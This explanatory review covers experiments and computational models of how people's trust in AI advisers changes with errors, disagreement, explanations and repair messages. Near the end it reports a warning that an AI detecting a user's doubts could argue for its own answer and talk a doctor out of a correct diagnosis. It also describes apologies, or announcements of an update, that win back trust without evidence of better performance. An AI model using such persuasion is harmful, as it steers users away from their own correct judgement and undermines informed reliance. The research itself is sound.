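Participants often gave way when the AI contradicted an extreme opinion. If they had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, they raised their estimate by an average of 29 percentage points after the AI disagreed. They lowered estimates of 90% or more by an average of 20 points, but moved estimates close to 50% only about 8 points towards the AI. Extreme estimates have more room to move, but participants clearly did not assume the AI was wrong every time it contradicted a view they held confidently.

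In 3,122 cases, about 5% of the total, a participant who had changed an earlier estimate gave an extreme one, then moved it by no more than 5 points when the AI contradicted it. On the next photo, participants moved their estimates an average of 3.6 points towards the AI's answer, compared with 7.1 points at other times.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and advice, the reduction was statistically significant but tiny (0.7 points, p = .021). The AI may also have been right in some of these cases, since the definition depends only on the participant's opinion.

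The same data show how shared errors raise agreement. If participants' errors had been independent of the AI's, the formula predicts that they would have agreed with it on about 56% of photos. They actually agreed on 62.5%, which implies that both were wrong on about 12% of photos instead of the predicted 9%, evidently because some faces misled both.

After the task, participants who knew nothing about the AI's performance estimated its accuracy at 67% on average, below the true figure of 76%. This fits Pescetelli and Yeung's prediction that people who rely on agreement will underestimate an adviser who is better than they are. However, participants who had been told the true figure still estimated 68% on average, so reliance on agreement may not explain the underestimate.

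### Brain responses to disagreement

In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias in human-AI teams*, Roeder recorded electrical brain activity while people learned whether an AI agreed with them. Participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, then saw the AI's supposed verdict. They rated its reliability several times but never learned which faces were real.

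Disagreement produced stronger N2 and P3 responses, two brain signals that often follow unexpected events. Their strength also varied with participants' ratings of the AI's reliability. This suggests that people react to a disagreement within a fraction of a second, even when nothing shows who is right.

It is less clear that the signals reflect trust. The AI agreed with the participant on a random 75% of trials and disagreed on the rest, without judging the faces. Participants were also right only about half the time, because the computer-generated faces were almost impossible to tell from real ones. So even if the AI had judged the faces, its agreement would have carried no information about its accuracy.

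Disagreements were also only a third as common as agreements, and rare events tend to produce a stronger P3 whatever they mean. Reviewers noted that the experiment had no comparison without an AI, so the responses may not be specific to AI advice. To separate surprise from distrust, researchers could make the AI disagree on most trials and check whether the stronger response then follows agreement.

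## How single reactions add up over many decisions

Adding up the average changes in trust from the picture experiment gave the most accurate aid a final trust score of 101 on a scale that ends at 100. A better model must make each change smaller as the person gains experience. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built such a model on three earlier findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes as people keep using the same machine.

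### Trust as a share of two totals

The model gives each person two running totals, one for good experiences with the AI (α) and one for bad experiences (β). Trust is the first total's share of the sum:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success by the AI adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, weight to β. The totals start above zero because people have some opinion of an AI before they use it. The model therefore describes a person with four numbers, the two starting totals and the two weights. It is named after the Beta distribution, a curve defined by the two totals that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is.

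Suppose the doctor has totals of 7 and 3, and a success adds 1 while a failure adds 3. A colleague who trusts the aid equally but has used it for much longer has totals of 35 and 15.

| Totals | Trust now | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.70 | 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73 | 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54 |
| 35 and 15 | 0.70 | 36 ÷ 51 = 0.71 | 35 ÷ 53 = 0.66 |

The same failure lowers the doctor's trust by 16 points and her colleague's by only 4. A failure changes the doctor's trust about six times as much as a success does, although it is weighted only three times as heavily. The rest of the difference comes from her fairly high trust, which makes a failure more surprising than a success.

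Over many decisions, the starting totals stop mattering. If the AI is right with probability r, trust settles at:

long-run trust = (r × success weight) ÷ (r × success weight + (1 - r) × failure weight)

With a weight of 1 for correct answers and 3 for errors, trust settles at 0.75 for an aid that is right 90% of the time and at 0.44 for one that is right 70% of the time. With equal weights, trust would settle at the aid's accuracy.

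This formula describes the picture experiment much better than simple addition does. If a failure weighs 1.7 times as much as a success, the formula gives long-run trust of 58, 70 and 84 in the three groups, close to the reported averages of 57, 74 and 82. But 1.7 is just the value that fits these averages, and 40 decisions may not be enough for trust to reach its long-run level. The ratio also implies that, at a trust of 74, a failure should have nearly five times the effect of a success, whereas in the experiment it had about three times the effect.

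The model does not account for whether the person was right or whether they followed the advice. It counts one success whether the aid corrected the person or the person wrongly overrode it, and one failure whether both were wrong or the person rightly overrode the aid. This probably makes predictions of trust only slightly worse. In the picture experiment, the three average gains were within 0.7 points of each other and the three losses within 1.3, while successes and failures differed by almost 6 points. The omission matters more for predicting reliance, because a doctor who was wrong along with the aid may also have lost confidence in herself.

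Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' photos. An automatic detector, right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, warned them of threats, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers estimated typical starting totals and weights from the other 38. They then adjusted these to fit the person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and predicted the remaining ratings.

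The predictions of Guo and Yang's model had a root mean square error of 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over participants. Two older models, one of them Lee and Moray's from 1992, had errors of 10.1 and 13.9 points. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang gave all three only the detector's record, and one of the older models normally uses the person's behaviour too. They also did not compare the model with repeating the person's last rating, which might do well once trust has settled. The new model's error fell to 5.9 points when people gave a rating every second trial and rose to 8.5 when they gave one every 25 trials.

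### Hidden levels of trust

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried to predict how people act on advice instead of what they say about the adviser. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, in this case low, medium or high trust. After each decision, the person may move to another state, with a probability that depends on the current state, the result of the last decision and the next task. The state affects how likely the person is to accept the next piece of advice.

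For example, suppose people accept 90% of advice when their trust is high, 70% when it is medium and 50% when it is low. Based on the doctor's past choices, the model estimates a 40% chance that her trust is high, 40% that it is medium and 20% that it is low. It therefore predicts a 74% chance that she will accept the next diagnosis (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). If she rejects it, the estimated chance that her trust was high drops from 40% to 15%, because people with high trust rarely reject advice. The model can therefore track her trust using only her choices.

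This model, unlike the Beta model, distinguishes four outcomes: accepting right advice, accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Li and colleagues fitted it to data from 245 online workers who judged from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 20 judgements with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned after each one whether their own answer was correct. Workers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

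Li and colleagues' model predicted individual workers' choices better than five alternatives, including three standard machine-learning methods. One alternative assumed that people weigh the expected gains and losses of following the AI. Another, adapted from the trust model by Hu, Akash and colleagues, did about as well for the group as a whole in some comparisons but significantly worse for individuals. Predictions also got significantly worse when Li and colleagues removed the last result from either the trust part of their model or the decision part. A result may therefore affect the next decision directly as well as through trust.

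In the fitted model, an AI's errors seem to affect people's trust more when they have followed its advice. Among people with high trust who had accepted the advice, the chance of staying at high trust was 15 percentage points greater if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Among those who had rejected it, the difference was 1 point. In the picture experiment, too, being misled reduced trust more than rightly overriding the AI did, but the gap was much smaller.

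Another result is hard to explain if the hidden states are levels of trust. People in the low state who accepted advice were 19 points more likely to stay there if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Li and colleagues labelled the states by how often people in them accepted advice, and did not ask anyone to rate their trust, so the states may also reflect habits or self-confidence. The workers also gave no initial answer, so someone who agreed with the AI all along counts as relying on it.

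These studies don't show which model is better, because Guo and Yang predicted only ratings, while Li and colleagues predicted only choices. A fuller model would include the person's self-confidence, which can affect reliance in the opposite direction from trust. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) fitted such a model to data from 340 people in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*. Their model estimates how likely a person is to rely on the machine for each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence.

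### Differences between people

The Beta model's errors are small partly because each person supplies ratings along the way. Srinivasan and Thomason found it much harder to estimate trust from the record of decisions alone. They tested five methods on 30 people who had each made 30 decisions. The best method, a regression that predicted the change in trust after each decision, had a correlation of 0.51 with reported trust, so it explained about a quarter of the variation. The AI's accuracy over the last five decisions had a correlation of only 0.35. None of the methods reliably detected when a person's trust was especially low or high. These results suggest that two people can see much the same record and report very different trust.

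Guo and Yang think people fall into distinct types. They sorted their 39 participants by how high their trust ratings were and how badly the model predicted those ratings, and found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in line with the detector's record, and it gradually settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling, while "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout. Only a few participants were disbelievers, and four of them gave ratings near zero almost every time.

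The method partly guarantees this result. If researchers sort people by how well a model predicts their behavior, one group will consist of people who behave as the model predicts. Sorting would produce groups even if people differed only by degree.

The types do seem to recur, though. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people who did a similar drone task with a less accurate detector, which was right 62–70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less from the technology, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and "masculinity", a measure of cultural values. A decision tree using seven such traits predicted a person's type correctly 70% of the time. How good that is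 depends on how common each type is. If 60% of people were Bayesian decision makers, guessing that type for everyone would be right 60% of the time. Chung and Yang also compared the types on 28 characteristics, so one or two of the seven differences could be due to chance.

Disbelieving the detector may sometimes reflect good judgement more than temperament. In the group with the least reliable detector, only 10 of the 100 scenes contained a threat, and 36 of the detector's 44 alarms were false. A participant who ignored it and never reported a threat would have been right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the detector.

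Chung and Yang describe two other studies that found different types. McMahon and colleagues divided people into "followers" and "preservers" by how they responded to a robot's recommendations, and Liu and colleagues divided them into "confident" and "skeptical" groups. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and regained more of it. The people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment who never changed their estimate of the AI don't obviously fit any of the three drone types either, since their estimates were stuck but not necessarily low. People clearly differ a great deal, but the number of types seems to depend on what researchers measure and how they sort it.

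### Early, late and severe errors

Experiments disagree about whether the same number of AI mistakes does more damage early or late. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen an AI do well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* also reports that early errors do more harm, but gives no figures.

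Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, got nearly the opposite result. Their 364 participants watched an AI classify 14 images while imagining they were looking for security threats in the military or for images harmful to children on social media. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm, on the first image, the last image or one in between. The false alarm was either severe or mild, according to ratings by a separate group. Participants then rated their trust once, from 1 to 5.

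Average trust was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild one there. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Some of those who saw the mistake first said they came to trust the AI because it got the rest right. A student experiment in a collection from the Berlin University Alliance likewise found higher trust after an early error than after a late one, but no difference in reliance.

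Much of the disagreement between the studies may come from when researchers asked people about their trust. Kahr and colleagues looked at the drop after an error and the recovery that followed. Freel and colleagues asked only at the end, when people with an early error had seen 13 successes since and people with a late one had seen none. The table shows how this could matter for someone who starts with a trust of 70 and sees one error in 14 decisions. It compares the Beta model, using the doctor's totals and weights, with a fading-memory rule, in which each success moves trust a tenth of the way towards 100 and each error moves it a tenth of the way towards 0.

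| Position of the error | Beta model: drop after the error | Beta model: final trust | Fading memory: drop after the error | Fading memory: final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 16 | 77 | 7 | 91 |
| Last decision | 10 | 77 | 9 | 83 |

The Beta model predicts a larger drop in trust after an early error, which fits Kahr and colleagues' interpretation. But it also predicts the same final trust whatever the order of results, because it uses only their totals. Fading memory explains why a late error leaves people with less trust at the end, but not why an early error would cause a larger drop. Both effects may occur, with trust becoming steadier as people gain experience but still depending more on recent results.

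The evidence on how severity affects trust is somewhat uncertain. Severe mistakes lowered average trust from 3.27 to 3.03, and the effect remained significant when Freel and colleagues excluded people who saw no mistake (p = .043). But the finding that late, severe mistakes are especially harmful weakened to p = .08 in that analysis. In the military setting, people who saw a severe mistake last rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no mistake. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points and not significant. This doesn't establish that the setting matters, because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people and the overall analysis found no significant effect of setting. Participants also watched the AI without giving answers themselves, so the study can't show whether a severe error hurts trust more when the person had the right answer.

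### When the AI gets better or worse

Trust generally follows an AI's accuracy if the accuracy stays constant. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, for example, people who estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases trusted a more accurate AI significantly more. It is less clear what happens when an AI improves or gets worse, as real systems often do after an update.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated their laboratory's earlier colour experiment but told participants the correct answer after every trial. Eighty online workers judged whether each of 300 images was mostly orange or mostly blue. As before, an automated assistant's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

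Trust did not follow the assistant's accuracy in either group. The group that began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout (p < .001), even after it became no better than a coin flip. Participants' self-confidence did not change significantly either. Their own accuracy, however, followed the assistant's, and more closely in the group that started with the perfect one. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people kept relying on the assistant without checking it enough.

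Under the Beta model, both groups should have ended with the same trust, but the measured gap did not close. Halfway through, the assistant had been right on 90 of 150 images for the first group and 135 of 150 for the second. With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, and ignoring the starting totals, trust would be 33 and 75 at that point. By the end, both groups had seen 225 successes and 75 failures, which would give each a trust of 50.

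First impressions may therefore last longer than the model allows. The University of Zurich's *Patricia Kahr receives her Doctorate!*, which summarises her later research on repeated use of AI, also says that early experiences may anchor people's behaviour. Alternatively, online workers who had to rate the same statement 30 times may have stopped thinking about it and kept giving the same answer, whatever they had come to believe.

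Even where Guo and Yang's model describes people well, it implies that experienced users will be slow to notice a decline in the AI. A doctor who has used a good aid for a long time might have totals of 90 for successes and 30 for failures, which puts her trust at 75. If an update makes the aid right only half the time, ten more cases would lower her trust to 68. The same ten cases would lower a new user's trust from 70 to 40 if the starting totals were 7 and 3. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the AI's ability never changes.

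### How trust affects the next decision

A change in trust matters mostly because of what the person does next. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this in the diagnosis task and in a task where people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions. They took the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed and grouped them by the person's last trust rating.

The doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high (26%, compared with 8%) and rejected more correct ones when it was low (68%, compared with 40%). Across the two tasks, the correlation between trust and the share of advice people accepted ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. They are so high partly because they are based on averages for each level of trust, which hide most of the variation between individual decisions.

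The doctors had no reason to defer to the aid in general, because they were right 74% of the time on their own and the aid was right about 71% of the time. But the results do not prove that high trust caused the mistakes. The researchers pooled decisions from different doctors, and the doctors who felt least sure of their own diagnoses may have both trusted the aid more and accepted more of its errors.

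Trust could also influence its own later changes, since it affects whether a person follows the AI and therefore which outcome comes next, but this effect seems weak. If the average changes from the picture experiment also apply to doctors, a doctor who is initially right when the aid is wrong loses 5.0 points of trust if she follows it and 3.7 if she doesn't. With high trust, she follows it 26% of the time, so her average loss is 0.26 × 5.0 + 0.74 × 3.7, or 4.0 points. With lower trust, it is 3.8. As long as she learns the correct answer either way, the aid's record affects her trust far more than whether she followed its advice. The effect would be stronger if low trust led her to stop consulting the aid, because she would then miss its successes.

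### Adapting explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason used this link between trust and mistakes to decide when the AI should add an explanation. If a person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a few sentences in support of its answer. If it was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. A language model wrote both kinds of explanation in advance. The researchers tested each kind separately, comparing groups who saw explanations never, every time, or only when their trust was past the threshold. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

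The ranges below cover three settings: diagnosis, science questions with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and science questions with an overconfident AI. They compare decisions made with adapted explanations to those made without them, and include only decisions made at the chosen level of trust.

| Explanation | Mistake it should prevent | Change in that mistake | Change in both mistakes combined | Change in correct final answers |
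|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, when trust is low | Rejecting correct advice | 13–31% fewer | 9–38% fewer | 10–19% more |
| Opposing, when trust is high | Accepting wrong advice | 10–23% fewer | 19–36% fewer | 8–20% more |

Explanations generally helped less when people saw them every time, and constantly showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations come across more misleading ones and stop trusting them. Giving the same person both kinds of explanation, each at the right moment, produced the best overall results.

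A pause can also help people with high trust, who wrongly accepted the AI's advice less often when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing it. For people with low trust, a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before it gave advice made no clear difference. They had no advice to consider during that wait, which may be why.

These experiments used simulated advice, so the researchers also tried a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is small and far weaker than current systems. Thirty people answered science questions with the ordinary version and 30 with one that adapted its explanations:

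| | Ordinary version | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The random assignment makes this better evidence than the correlations between trust and mistakes. But the main comparisons use only decisions made when trust was low or high, and the explanations may have changed which people reached those levels of trust and how often. People with persistently low trust also contributed more of the low-trust decisions than others did.

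An AI in ordinary use would also have trouble estimating trust, because people don't rate their trust after every answer and the record of decisions predicts it poorly. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could misuse the method. An AI that detects a user's doubts and then argues for its own answer could help a sceptical doctor, or talk her out of a correct diagnosis.

### Repairing trust after errors

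An AI that has lost a person's trust through errors can regain some of it by being right, but what it tells the person also matters. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested this with 300 people. Half judged an AI's labels for animals, and the other half judged its labels for shapes. Some items were familiar, such as cats or circles, and others were obscure animals or invented shapes. Participants received no feedback, so they could check the AI only on the familiar items.

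Participants used the AI's answers on familiar items to judge it on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would accept its label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labeled a familiar one correctly. This is reasonable if the AI is about equally good at both, but it could mislead someone whose AI is good only at easy cases.

The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale for shapes, and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. Before the last ten items, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or gave no message. Its accuracy then improved by the same amount whichever of these it did.

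Announcing an update worked best. It left trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did in both tasks, and raised trust above its original level. An apology came second. The reported differences imply an advantage of about 0.3 points over no message, but Pareek and colleagues report a significant advantage only over denial, which had the worst results. Without any message, trust recovered only partly.

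The Beta model may explain why an update might work better than an apology. If the AI has really changed, its old record is a poor guide to how it will perform now, so a person has good reason to discard the old totals and start again. An apology expresses regret but gives no reason to expect fewer errors. Because the participants' AI did improve after the announcement, the experiment can't show how people would react if the AI announced an update and then kept making mistakes, or how much more trust it would lose the second time.

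The timing of a message can matter as well. In an experiment by Nayyar and Wagner (*When Should a Robot Apologize*, 2018), a robot made a mistake and later offered to lead people to an exit in an emergency. Only 40% followed it if it had apologised or made a promise straight after the mistake, but 79% did if it waited until the emergency. Greetings and other neutral remarks had no such effect. An apology may be more persuasive when people are about to decide, but here it persuaded them to follow a robot that had given no new evidence that it knew the way.
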